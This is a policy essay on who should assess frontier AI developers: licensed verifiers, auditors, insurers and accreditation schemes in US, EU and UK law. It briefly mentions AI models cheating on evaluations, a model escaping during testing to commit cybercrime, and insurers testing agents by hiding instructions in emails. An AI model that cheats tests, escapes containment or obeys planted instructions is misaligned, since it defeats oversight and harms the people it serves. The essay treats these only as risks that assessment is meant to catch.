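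The annual auditor would check whether a developer has kept to its own safety framework, while the IVO would check whether the framework is good enough. Suppose a developer commits in its framework to testing once a year whether its models can help with biological weapons, and it releases a new model every two months. If it runs the yearly test, the auditor can report full compliance, while the IVO can object that the testing is too infrequent. The auditor would need relevant expertise and could have no financial interest in the developer, but would not need a licence.

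Under the EU's AI Act, providers check their own systems for most of the uses it lists as "high-risk", such as hiring, credit scoring and education. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly in two cases. The first is biometric identification and similar systems, where the provider needs a notified body unless it has fully applied officially recognised standards or specifications. The second is AI inside products, such as many medical devices, that already need an outside check under other EU laws.

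The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models, the main product of frontier developers, and notified bodies do not assess them. A bank that builds a hiring tool on a frontier model would normally do its own assessment of the tool, and no notified body would examine the underlying model.

### What assessors may see and who reads their findings

An IVO under the FRONTIER Act could demand timely access to unredacted documents, staff, systems and anything else it reasonably needed, for as long as the engagement lasted. METR, by comparison, had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5. The developer could impose security rules if they were narrowly tailored to protect trade secrets and confidential business information. The IVO would have to describe any significant limit on its access in its report. Its work would also cover models the developer uses only internally, which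 a test before public release can easily miss.

The annual auditor would have similar access, but a developer could make the auditor read documents on its premises and restrict note-taking and copying.

The bill would also change who sees a finding first. OpenAI and Anthropic could review METR's texts before publication, whereas an IVO would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The steps after that run to a timetable:

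- Within 14 days of receiving the report, the developer tells the IVO what it has done or will do about the recommendations.
- Within another seven days, the IVO gives a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
- Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer sends the government its response with the IVO's opinion, and publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

If new information undermined an earlier conclusion, the IVO would have seven days to submit a supplementary report. This deadline suits frontier models, which change within weeks. The public would see less than the government, because a developer could redact trade secrets, security details and other sensitive material. But the Under Secretary could review a redaction if a federal or participating state attorney general thought it too broad.

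Unlike Hadfield and Clark's assessors, an IVO would have no power under the bill itself to order changes. A developer must answer the IVO's recommendations, but the bill does not make rejecting one, alone, a violation. The Under Secretary's rules could require corrective action in some circumstances.

In California, an auditor registered under AB 1405 gives its report to the company it audited. The report must cover the audit's results, suggested fixes, and any gaps in the evidence or access. Listing the gaps is useful discipline, but the company already knows what access it withheld. The law does not require the company to publish the report or send it to the state.

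An IVO under SB 813 reports to the state every year, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. It summarises its standards and methods and describes changes in its funding or governance that bear on its independence. It does not have to report what it found at any developer. Routine reports to the state under these two laws would not show whether any model had passed.

The EU gives notified bodies generous access in the cases that involve them. They can examine the provider's technical documents and the data used to train and test a system. They can inspect the trained model only on a reasoned request and after other reasonable means have failed. They must also tell the national authority which certificates they have issued, refused or withdrawn.

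### How an assessor loses its status

SB 813 leaves the agency to write the procedures for suspending or terminating a designation. The agency must consider failures to follow appropriate standards, material misstatements, conflicts of interest, poor documentation, lapses in cybersecurity, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence. All of these concern how the IVO works. The list does not include harmful models, although the agency could treat one as evidence that the IVO is incompetent.

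Under AB 1405, the agency may investigate reports of misconduct, and auditors may not punish employees who make them. A violation can lead to removal from the register and referral to the Attorney General. The auditor first gets written notice and a chance to fix the problem or contest the removal. The system's weakness is that it relies on complaints, because outsiders rarely see an AI audit and a client has little reason to complain about a lenient one. Massachusetts audits contaminated sites every year, whether or not anyone has complained.

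The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if models the IVO had verified failed to achieve acceptable protection. The IVO would keep its licence only if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate fix, and the models fell short because the developer failed to act. This exception would give IVOs a strong reason to report problems in writing.

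The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce or validate earlier findings, and so could catch a lax IVO without waiting decades for a disaster to expose it. An IVO would also lose its licence if technology had made its methods obsolete, even if it had been honest. These powers are open to Weil's objection, because they depend on a government office that can recognise a failed safeguard or an outdated test.

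As under Ball's proposal, revocation would be hard to use if several developers depended on the same assessor. The EU addresses this by allowing a certificate to remain valid for nine months after a notified body loses its status, provided that the national authority confirms there is no risk and another notified body takes over responsibility.

### Referrals and emergency orders

An IVO's strongest power under the FRONTIER Act would be to refer a matter to the Secretary of Commerce. If it determined that a model's protections were inadequate in a way that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", it would have to do so within 72 hours. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use.

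An IVO that reaches that conclusion at noon on a Monday has to refer the case by noon on Thursday. The Secretary can issue a provisional order without prior notice if the danger leaves no time to give it. The developer then has ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary has 30 days from the request to rule. If both use all their time, the ruling comes on day 40. The provisional order lapses on day 45, so the Secretary has five days left to issue a final one. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly, but each renewal requires a new finding.

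A company that disobeyed the order would face a civil penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The order would usually also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. A developer could challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington, but the order would stay in force unless the court decided otherwise.

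The bill's trigger for referral is unclear. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is already a foreseeable chance of harm. Read literally, this could cover any serious risk that exists today, even if disaster is unlikely. A cautious IVO might refer many cases, while another might assume that Congress meant danger within days and refer none. An IVO that wants to keep its clients has a reason to prefer the narrow reading.

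The Secretary's power would cover all frontier developers, but only the very large ones would have an IVO monitoring them. For the others, the government would depend on incident reports, audits and its own investigations. The same section would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised bans but make the government's response depend on one department.

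### When the duties start and which state laws would survive

California's agency has until 1 January 2028 to develop the criteria for IVOs, but SB 813 sets no deadline for designating one. The register of auditors and the ban on unregistered covered audits start a year after the criteria are due.

If the federal FRONTIER Act became law on 1 January 2027, the licensing rules would be due by the end of June, and existing large developers would need their first audits by January 2028. The duty to retain an IVO would start a year after the Under Secretary first licensed one with the capacity to take on a client. If that happened in January 2028, very large developers would have until January 2029 to retain one. The duty would never start if no one qualified, and it could start when only one IVO was available. The bill would require the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes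 for Congress, to report each year on the number, capacity and independence of IVOs.

The EU has postponed the main duties under its AI Act. Rules on notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but the requirements for listed high-risk uses have moved from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. Notified bodies therefore have more time to prepare and less immediate demand for their work.

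If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, some state duties would end. The bill would stop states from imposing new substantive obligations on AI developers for transparency, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting related to catastrophic risk. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office names Illinois's SB 315, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, all frontier safety laws, as targets.

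SB 813 and AB 1405 would probably survive in large part, because they place duties on assessors and the bill protects developers. Connecticut's pilot might survive for the same reason. But a state could no longer require a frontier developer to hire one of its approved assessors to examine catastrophic risk. Those assessors could still find other work, because the bill still lets states regulate companies that use AI, for example to screen job applicants, and set rules for AI that state governments buy.

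## The case for making insurers the assessors

An IVO that wrongly passed a dangerous model could lose its licence under the FRONTIER Act, but the bill would not make it compensate people the model harmed. Some scholars and insurers think that whoever judges the risk should also pay when the judgment is wrong.

Weil would require AI developers to carry liability insurance and let the insurer do the work of an IVO. Before selling a policy, the insurer would have to estimate how much harm the developer might cause. If it set the price too low, it would lose money on claims, and if it set the price too high, the developer would go to a rival. The insurer could hire the same specialists as an IVO or pay an outside firm to do the testing, in which case the firm would answer to a client that loses money when the assessment is wrong.

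Congress could add the insurance requirement by amending the FRONTIER Act, and developers would get no legal immunity in return for buying cover. The government would set the minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent and followed ordinary conduct rules. Weil says neither job requires officials to judge which models are safe, so the proposal avoids his own objection to licensing assessors. But setting the minimum is harder than he allows, because an official choosing between $1 billion and $20 billion needs some idea of the damage a model could do.

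Cristian Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision. His paper *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that insurance can make an industry safer only where companies already take too little care and the insurer's efforts outweigh the carelessness that insurance encourages, known as moral hazard. People who fear a dangerous power tool can buy a different one, which gives its maker a reason to be careful, but the victims of an AI model that escapes during testing and commits cybercrimes have no such choice. Trout therefore thinks insurers have the most room to improve safety in rare, catastrophic accidents that harm people who are not the company's customers.

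### Why a developer might ignore its largest risks

Suppose a developer has $2 billion of assets and each year runs a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is

0.01 × $10 billion = $100 million a year.

But no court can collect more than the developer has, so its expected liability is only

0.01 × $2 billion = $20 million a year.

The other $80 million falls on the victims. Lawyers call such a developer judgment-proof, because a judgment above $2 billion costs it nothing extra.

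Now suppose better monitoring would halve the chance of disaster and cost $30 million a year. It would prevent $50 million of expected harm, so it is worth buying. But it would save the developer only $10 million, so the developer won't buy it.

A law then requires $5 billion of cover. An insurer that just breaks even charges a premium of 0.01 × $5 billion, or $50 million a year. After a disaster, the insurer pays its $5 billion and the victims take the developer's $2 billion. The risk now costs the developer $70 million a year: the $50 million premium plus $20 million in expected liability. Monitoring would halve both amounts, saving the developer $35 million a year, so the developer buys it.

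This works only if the insurer notices the monitoring and lowers the premium.

| | Yearly cost of the risk to the developer | Saving from monitoring that costs $30 million | Does the developer buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $20 million | $10 million | No |
| $5 billion of cover, same premium either way | $70 million | $10 million | No |
| $5 billion of cover, lower premium with monitoring | $70 million | $35 million | Yes |

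The cover still leaves victims with $30 million of expected harm. If the monitoring cost $40 million, the developer would still refuse it, even though society would gain. Covering all of the harm would take $8 billion of insurance.

The developer would not buy this policy voluntarily, because it would lose its $2 billion in the disaster whether or not it was insured. Weil and Trout therefore both want the law to require cover. Trout cites strong evidence from environmental liability that companies take less care when they cannot pay for the damage. He also cites Judson Boomhower's 2019 study of drilling companies as evidence that compulsory cover can help.

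Insurance can also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent smaller losses. An uninsured developer would pay for a $1 billion loss itself, but under the policy the insurer would pay, unless the contract included a deductible, which is the first part of each loss that the developer must cover. Weil wants compulsory insurance to include this kind of cost-sharing.

A law could instead make the developer hold $7 billion of its own assets. That would also raise the yearly cost of the risk to $70 million, but it would tie up those assets and would not bring in an outside assessor. Trout notes that economic theory does not show which approach is better. Asset requirements may work better when a company mainly controls how likely an accident is, and insurance when it mainly controls how bad the accident would be.

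### How underwriting works as an assessment

Insurers usually price a risk from years of past claims. For AI agents, that record is thin and goes out of date within months. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) therefore argues that insurers should test each system as it is now.

This July 2026 report has 37 authors, including staff of AIUC, the insurers QBE and Generali, and the broker Aon. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI also took part, as did Weil, though only Trout necessarily endorses every claim. The report argues that businesses could buy AI cover with limits in the billions by 2030 if insurers pool data and agree on standards. Several of the authors' employers would profit from that market. PYMNTS's *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* reports that some industry figures call the report's warnings overblown and part of a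 campaign to sell new products.

Suppose a bank wants insurance for an AI agent that answers customers and handles refunds. The bank first fills in an application. The underwriter, who decides whether to insure the bank and on what terms, asks whether the agent can issue a refund itself or only suggest one, how often staff overrule it, and who is responsible for it.

The underwriter might also ask that person to explain the "rule of two", under which an agent should have at most two of three powers: reading untrusted material, seeing private data, and acting on the outside world. An agent that reads customers' emails and sees their accounts should therefore not send money without a human's approval.

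Applicants often answer questionnaires wrongly, by mistake or on purpose, so testing comes next. Testers give the agent typical refund requests and count its errors. They then attack it, for example by hiding instructions in an email, to find the worst thing they can make it do. If several agents work together, the testers might feed false data to one and see whether the error spreads.

The results help to set the price. Trout and colleagues give this formula:

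premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin).

Severity is the cost of one failure, probability is the chance of failure per use, and exposure is the amount of use. The system factor adjusts for the agent's safeguards, and the sector factor adjusts for the type of business. Accumulation accounts for a single fault that affects many of the insurer's clients at once.

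Suppose a failure costs $20,000 and the agent fails once in 100,000 conversations. With 5 million conversations a year, the expected loss is $1 million. The underwriter multiplies this by 0.8 for good safeguards, 1.5 for banking and 1.1 for accumulation. With a profit margin of 10%, the premium is about $1.47 million. If the testers found weak safeguards and the underwriter raised the first factor to 1.6, the premium would double. Nuclear insurers have also long varied premiums, by up to about 40%, based on engineers' safety reports, according to Trout and colleagues.

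The insurer can also refuse cover or attach conditions. Trout and colleagues suggest two rounds of audit with time for repairs in between. A bank would keep its terms if it fixed its agent, and otherwise would pay more or lose its cover. The policy could also require detailed logs, so that after an accident the insurer could compare what the bank did with what it had promised.

Once the policy starts, testers would repeat the technical tests about every three months and the full audit every year. In time, the companies that supply AI models could tell the insurer which model the bank uses, whether its content filters are on and how often the agent moves money. When the policy ends, the insurer would set a new price or decline to renew. Weil would use annual policies for frontier developers too. A new frontier training run, or a decision to publish a model's weights, would trigger a fresh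 assessment.

An insurer would have a reason to keep assessing a developer for as long as the policy ran, unlike an assessor hired for a single test. A developer required by law to have insurance could not easily refuse the insurer access.

But an insurer with money at stake still has to know which tests to trust. Trout and colleagues expect the early years of heavy auditing to show which tests predict losses, so nobody knows yet. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol varied widely depending on the scoring rule, and an insurer would have had no claims record to help it choose among those results. Weil replies that an insurer needs only a price at which it is willing to provide cover, and that it would charge more where the evidence was unclear. A developer could then lower its premium by making its systems easier to examine.

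### What insurers sell now

AIUC ties insurance to assessment most closely. Fortune (2025) reports that its founding team includes Rune Kvist, an early Anthropic employee, and Rajiv Dattani, a former chief operating officer of METR. The company wrote a standard for AI agents, AIUC-1, and insures only clients certified under it. Outside evaluators test the client's agent every quarter, and the agent has to reach set scores.

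AIUC-1 is more specific than its main alternatives. It requires safeguards against hallucinations (false statements that an AI system presents as fact), such as filters that check whether a source supports an answer. ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI, does not mention hallucinations. AIUC revises its standard quarterly, while ISO standards go years between revisions. These comparisons come from Trout and colleagues, who disclose that AIUC employs some of them, including Trout.

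AIUC offers cover of up to $50 million, and one known client is ElevenLabs, an AI voice company. These details come from *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The paper also describes three other products.

Since 2018, Munich Re, a large German insurer, has sold aiSure, a policy that pays if an AI system fails to meet an accuracy or error rate agreed with the client. Munich Re has both evaluated and insured an AI tool for screening mortgages. This arrangement suits a narrow tool because the same agreed number can be used to assess the tool and to settle a claim, but no such number exists for the risk that a frontier model helps a terrorist.

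Armilla AI offers up to $25 million of insurance cover against poor performance, hallucinations and other inaccuracies, and breaches of regulation. It chooses the clients, but two syndicates at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, back the policies with their money. Unless Armilla's pay depends on later claims, it could profit from policies that lose money for the syndicates.

Testudo Global launched its product in January 2026 with the broker Gallagher Re and MIT. It covers medium and large companies that use generative AI, and it pays out when someone sues them. CSIS does not name any clients of Armilla or Testudo, or say how deeply either company tests a client's systems.

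These products mainly serve companies that build or use AI applications. AIUC-1 has no controls for the developers of the underlying models, and Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that begin with those models. Under such a policy, an insurer might closely study a customer-service agent built on Claude without examining Anthropic. Cover for frontier developers is also small. CSIS cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had up to $300 million in cover for emerging AI risks, 6% of the $5 billion in the example above.

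Insurers can therefore test and price some AI systems, but nobody has yet tried Weil's proposal on the companies he has in mind.

### Where an insurer's interests differ from the public's

A liability insurer pays when the law holds its client responsible, not whenever its client causes harm. If victims have to prove negligence and cannot, the insurer pays nothing, even if it assessed the risk badly. It may then gain more from hiring good lawyers than good engineers. Trout and colleagues acknowledge evidence that insurers have sometimes helped clients hide damaging information.

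*Insuring Emerging Risks From AI*, a report from the Institute for Law & AI, recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some uses. Under strict liability, victims do not have to prove carelessness, so an insurer's losses would match the actual harm more closely.

An insurer also finds out very slowly whether it has priced rare disasters correctly. Suppose it mistakes the 1% risk above for 0.1% and charges $5 million for the policy instead of $50 million. It would still have a 90% chance of going ten years without a claim, and during that time it would look efficient. If it held only $1 billion of capital, it would be judgment-proof too.

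Solvency rules exist to prevent that, but they depend on someone estimating the risk correctly. They typically require insurers to hold enough capital to cover a once-in-200-years loss. Taken alone, a 1% annual risk would fall within that test, but not if the insurer mistakenly estimated it at 0.1%. The mistake that made the premium too low could therefore also leave the insurer without the capital to pay. A regulator would have to know something about AI to catch the mistake, which weakens Weil's claim that the government could leave the technical judgments to insurers.

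Weil accepts that for the most extreme catastrophes an insurer would have no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of the risks that premiums do not reflect. He also argues that the precautions against ordinary harms and extreme ones overlap. Better containment during testing, for example, reduces both ordinary claims and the chance of a disaster that no insurer could cover.

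Weil relies on competition between insurers to keep prices accurate. But insurers sometimes underprice a risk to win business, so Trout recommends a single specialised insurer that covers a few large developers for catastrophes only. Ideally it would be a mutual, owned by its clients. Each developer would then help pay for the others' disasters and so have a reason to insist that they take care. Trout would also bar pure captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, because the developer would still bear its own losses.

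The companies that a mutual assesses would also own it, and they might all prefer an easy inspection. They would also be rivals, and so poorly suited to read each other's most sensitive files. Trout's design deals better with underpricing, but Weil's keeps the assessor further from the industry.

### Insurers that rely on licensed assessors

CSIS would keep licensed assessors and have insurers use their findings. Fathom, which developed the IVO model, paid for the CSIS paper, so Fathom has an interest in that proposal, just as AIUC has an interest in insurance.

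Insurers often do not know which AI models a client uses or whether the safeguards it describes exist. Under the CSIS plan, governments would license IVOs, and federal standards bodies would help the industry agree on tests. An IVO would examine the client, and the insurer would use the IVO's report to set the client's premium. CSIS points out that California's elected insurance commissioner could encourage insurers to offer certified clients lower premiums without any new law.

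CSIS replies to Weil that an insurer relying on an IVO's report still risks its own money on the policy. This narrows the disagreement, because Weil would also let an insurer hire an outside assessor. The main difference is that the insurer chooses the assessor under Weil's plan, while the company being assessed does under most IVO schemes.

Insurers could add a check that the licensing laws lack. If clients certified by one IVO produced twice as many claims as those certified by another, an insurer could stop giving the first IVO's clients a discount. This would work for common losses, such as mistaken refunds, but would do little for biological weapons, because both IVOs' clients would probably have no claims for decades.

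The plan could also fail if a certificate protected its holder in court. Ohio's House Bill 628, which was still in committee in early August 2026, would presume that a verified company is not liable for the kinds of harm the IVO checked. To overcome that presumption, a victim would need clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct, or evidence just as strong that the company misled the IVO or concealed a serious risk. A certificate based on a careless assessment would then save the insurer almost as much money as one based on a careful assessment, so the insurer would have little reason to check how well the assessment was done.

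CSIS treats the Ohio bill as a model, but the bill's legal protection for companies undermines CSIS's argument that insurers would keep IVOs honest. Connecticut's pilot mostly avoids this problem because certification there counts as evidence in a lawsuit but doesn't fully shield the company.

### Did insurance make boilers, wiring and cars safer?

The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company is the closest precedent for Weil's plan. From 1866, its engineers inspected the boilers it insured, and the company paid if one exploded. Weil credits insurers with building the inspection system that made boilers safer but gives no figures for its effect.

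That effect is hard to separate from other causes. Owners who paid for inspections may already have been more careful than other owners, so fewer explosions among Hartford's clients would not prove that the inspections worked. Voluntary insurance also left many people at risk. In 1905 a boiler explosion at a shoe factory in Brockton, Massachusetts, killed 58 people. The state passed boiler rules two years later, and American engineers published a national code in 1915. From then on, insurers, lawmakers and engineers were all working to make boilers safer, so the improvement cannot be attributed to insurance alone.

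Fire insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories (UL) in 1894 to test electrical equipment, when faulty wiring put their own money at risk. Its mark became an informal test of whether a product was insurable, and building codes later required certified products.

Trout and colleagues give the example of arc-fault circuit interrupters, devices that cut the power when wiring sparks. UL issued a standard for them in 1996, and the US National Electrical Code began to require them in 1999. Government engineers estimated that the devices could prevent at least half of electrical fires. Home fires involving electrical failure fell from over 63,000 in 1996 to about 46,000 in 2019, a drop of 27%. That drop also includes the effect of any other changes, such as the replacement of old wiring.

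By then, insurers had stopped funding UL, and manufacturers paid for its tests. UL's history therefore supports the claim that insurers can create a good assessor, but not that an assessor needs insurers' funding to stay good. Weil's explanation is that people who buy a kettle are usually the ones it might hurt, so manufacturers want a mark that buyers trust. Much of the harm from AI could fall on people other than the customers, and he thinks insurers have to supply the pressure that customers would not, which is plausible but not tested by UL's history.

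The strongest evidence comes from cars. In 1959, insurers founded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which crash-tests cars and publishes ratings. The risk of serious injury or death in a rollover is 27% lower in cars from 2010 to 2016 than in those from 1995 to 1999. Trout and colleagues attribute much of the improvement to changes that manufacturers made in response to the institute's ratings. They also say insurers contributed to the 90% fall in deaths per mile over the 20th century, but the institute did not exist for much of that century.

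Compulsory insurance did not lead to this quickly. Massachusetts required drivers to carry it in 1927, 32 years before the institute opened. The insurance also covers drivers, while the ratings put pressure on manufacturers, who redesigned their cars because buyers could compare the scores. Regulators then raised the legal minimum. A confidential assessment of a frontier developer by its own insurer would give customers no scores to compare.

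For both wiring and cars, insurers jointly funded a separate organisation that published standards or ratings. These precedents support a shared testing laboratory more than they support having competing insurers each examine their own clients. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers set up or support such a body for AI, to study failures that could spread across many companies at once.

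## The case for standards and accreditation before licences

Software trade groups, and broadly the UK government, want engineers to agree on how to test AI systems, and accreditation bodies to check who can run the tests properly, before legislators give the findings legal weight. This order has a precedent in electrical safety, where Underwriters Laboratories published its standard for arc-fault interrupters three years before the US electrical code began to require the devices.

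### Why a licence could come too early

The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, made this case to the author of SB 813 on 25 August 2026, the day after legislators removed the bill's standards commission. The alliance welcomed the change but still called the scheme premature, because California had not decided which uses of AI need an outside check or what the check should cover.

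Its best point is that customers and courts could take the state's designation of an IVO as a sign of quality, even though SB 813 does not require an IVO to have a minimum amount of experience, a record of similar work, accreditation or independently validated methods.

An agency that tried to demand more would soon face unsettled scientific questions. METR's results for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, depended on how METR scored cheating. Suppose two applicants propose opposite scoring rules. If the agency approves only one, it settles an open scientific question by administrative decision and gives the winner a commercial reason to defend its rule. If it approves both, customers can't tell from the approval what a score means.

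The California Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to AB 1405, the bill for a register of auditors. In a joint letter that the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) quotes, the Chamber and three other trade groups called AI auditing "virtually non-existent" and said it lacked standard procedures and rules for auditors' conduct. According to an AI-written summary from Citizen Portal, *Committee advances bill to register third‑party AI auditors after split testimony* (2025), the Chamber's witness told a July 2025 hearing that a register without clear standards would "breed distrust". The committee drew the opposite conclusion from the joint letter, reasoning that if the main obstacle to audits is that nobody has decided who may do them, the state has a reason to start deciding.

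The Chamber also argued that seven commissioners could not master standards for medicine, banking, transport and every other field that uses AI. The commission has since been dropped, but the agency that now writes the criteria for IVOs faces the same range of subjects.

The alliance's complaints that SB 813 sets too few requirements and that it could favour particular methods are weaker. A law that leaves the criteria to an agency does not freeze any method, since the agency can revise them without a new statute. The greater risk is in court, where an audit done to an "identified" standard counts as relevant evidence. The alliance objected that the bill did not say who identifies a standard, and warned that companies might buy audits just to protect themselves.

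The letter argues for fewer outside assessors as well as better ones. For high-risk uses, the alliance wants companies to run their own risk-management programmes and impact assessments. Those may be useful, but they would leave developers judging themselves.

The UK government has no such stake in avoiding audits, but its 2025 roadmap is also cautious. The government compared three ways to improve the quality of assessors: certifying individual practitioners, certifying the processes that assessors use, and accrediting firms. It chose to begin with individuals because it thought the market was too immature for the other two. Certifying a process could suggest a consensus that does not exist, and it can be slow. Approval under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for security products, took six months to a year on average. If an AI assessor had to wait that long to change its test,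 the developer might already have replaced the model.

The UK government considered even a regulated profession premature, so it started with the groundwork. A consortium chaired by BCS, the Chartered Institute for IT, is responsible for this, and its tasks include listing the information assessors need from their clients. techUK's *One year on* describes that work as under way. It also reports that a Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, was launched to pursue the aims of an £11 million fund for new assessment methods. After a year, the UK still had no agreed way to show that an AI assessor was competent.

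### How accreditation works

Suppose a hospital in Japan wants to buy an AI scheduling tool from a British company it has never heard of. Accreditation can give it some reason to trust the company, in four steps:

1. The company organises its work to meet the AI management standard ISO/IEC 42001.
2. A certification firm audits the company against that standard and issues a certificate. The firm has to meet a standard of its own, ISO/IEC 42006.
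3. An accreditation body, such as UKAS in Britain, checks the certification firm. It reads the firm's files, watches its auditors at work and can withdraw its accreditation.
4. Accreditation bodies in different countries inspect one another and agree to accept one another's decisions. The hospital can then treat the British certificate much as it would a Japanese one.

Governments would gain from this too. TechNet, another trade group, fears that Ohio, Connecticut and California will each define good practice differently, so that a developer cannot satisfy all three. If the states all accepted the same accreditation, a developer could use one assessor in every one of them, and no state would need a large technical office to examine applicants.

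The third step is recent for AI. When the UK government published its roadmap, UKAS was still piloting accreditation for firms that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001. UKAS describes the pilot as part of a global project.

However carefully everyone does these checks, the certificate covers only what the first standard covers. Anthropic obtained a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001 in January 2025, but METR still found that Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. Both judgments can be right, because the certificate concerns how a company organises its work, while METR was checking whether one of the company's arguments was sound.

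Five standards matter most. The first applies to companies that develop or use AI, and the other four apply to the organisations that check those companies.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves out for frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | A company's policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits for AI | How much danger is acceptable, and which tests a model must pass |
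| ISO/IEC 42006 | The competence and impartiality of firms that certify companies under 42001 | Skill at testing a model |
| ISO/IEC 17020 | Inspection bodies, whose staff often rely on professional judgment | What an inspector should accept as an adequate safeguard |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Testing laboratories, including the validity of their methods and the uncertainty of their results | Proven methods for measuring deception or loss of control |
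| ISO/IEC 17065 | Firms that certify products, processes and services | A safety standard for the model, and a rule for when an update makes the certificate out of date |

ISO/IEC 17025 is the standard closest to METR's work, but it would be demanding, because a laboratory has to show that its method suits its purpose. METR would struggle to get its time-horizon figures for GPT-5.6 Sol accredited, since METR itself does not trust them. Those who want accreditation in place before licences can fairly say that it is meant to screen out such figures.

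*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes whether an assessor can apply a method properly from whether the method supports the conclusion, two questions that a licence could easily blur. Forensic science has had to deal with both. To check assessors' competence, the paper suggests proficiency tests, with some hidden among their ordinary cases. To check the methods, it points to reviews that examine the evidence for a forensic method and the limits of its use. It also calls for assessors to say openly when no reliable method exists. According to the paper, the criteria and institutions needed to accredit or certify AI evaluators do not currently exist.

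New standards may not fill the gap soon. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) plans to draft a general standard for testing AI and pass it to the international standards bodies. According to its outline, the draft will avoid prescribing specific methods because they are changing quickly. In *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), the Frontier Model Forum asked for an appendix with separate guidance on advanced general-purpose models. A standard this general would last longer, but two assessors could follow it and still disagree about the same model.

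### What existing guidance asks of an assessor

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI already requires outside evaluators to have expertise in the particular danger, experience of testing models, adequate information security and a commitment to protect the developer's secrets. It does not require accreditation. A developer that finds no suitable evaluator must allow for the extra uncertainty.

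These criteria don't specify, for example, how much experience is enough or which financial ties would disqualify someone. Almost a year after the code of July 2025, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators, to help develop the requirements. The Commission has since published a report on the workshop, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Developers had therefore promised to look for qualified, independent evaluators before the Commission had worked out in detail who would qualify.

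US federal guidance concentrates on the tests. NIST (2026) reported in February that its Center for AI Standards and Innovation had released draft best practices for automated benchmark evaluations, in which software runs a fixed set of tasks and scores the answers. None of the recommendations would stop an assessor from owning shares in the company it was testing.

Assessors have written their own rules on independence. In December 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of twelve research organisations that Transluce founded and chairs, published AEF-1. Transluce's *Governance* page describes it as a standard and checklist for independent evaluations. AEF-1 bars people from taking part in evaluating a company if they or their immediate family directly own shares in it.

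In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. In response, the AI Evaluator Forum's open letter *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) set out stricter conditions. Under these conditions, no frontier developer should own or govern the evaluator or have other significant business with it, and no payment should depend on the findings. The evaluator should control what it publishes and disclose what access it had.

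| | Expertise | Independence | Who checks the assessor |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice | Knowledge of the particular danger and experience of testing models | Required, with details still in development in mid-2026 | The developer that hires it |
| AEF-1 and the forum's letter | Deep technical expertise in the area of risk | No shares, no ownership by a frontier developer, no payment tied to findings | Assessors apply the rules themselves |
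| AB 1405 (California) | The specialised skills that each audit needs | No recent significant role in the work under review, and no job-seeking with the client during the audit | A state agency, mainly after complaints |
| ISO/IEC 17025 | Competence in each accredited test | Impartiality, with risks to it under review | An accreditation body |

California's AB 1405 is stricter about employment conflicts than AEF-1, the assessors' own standard. Bak-Coleman (2026) writes in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that AEF-1's employment check misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending job offers. He imagines a developer offering an evaluator a job at four times their current salary during an evaluation. AB 1405 might not stop such an unsolicited offer, but it would stop the evaluator from applying for the job. If legislators had waited for the profession to write its own rules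 and then copied them, the law would have been weaker.

Other guidance relies on disclosure. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), asks evaluators to signal possible conflicts of interest. Disclosure helps readers who can judge how serious a conflict is, but customers who cannot tell a good test from a bad one will often struggle to judge that too.

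Security can also conflict with independence. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) suggest that developers could issue evaluators with company-managed devices and log their activity, which would help to detect theft. They also warn that too much control over an evaluator's notes could undermine the assessment. An accreditation body could reduce this conflict by checking assessors' security in advance, which would give developers less reason to demand control of assessors' laptops.

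### Two American schemes that combine accreditation with official approval

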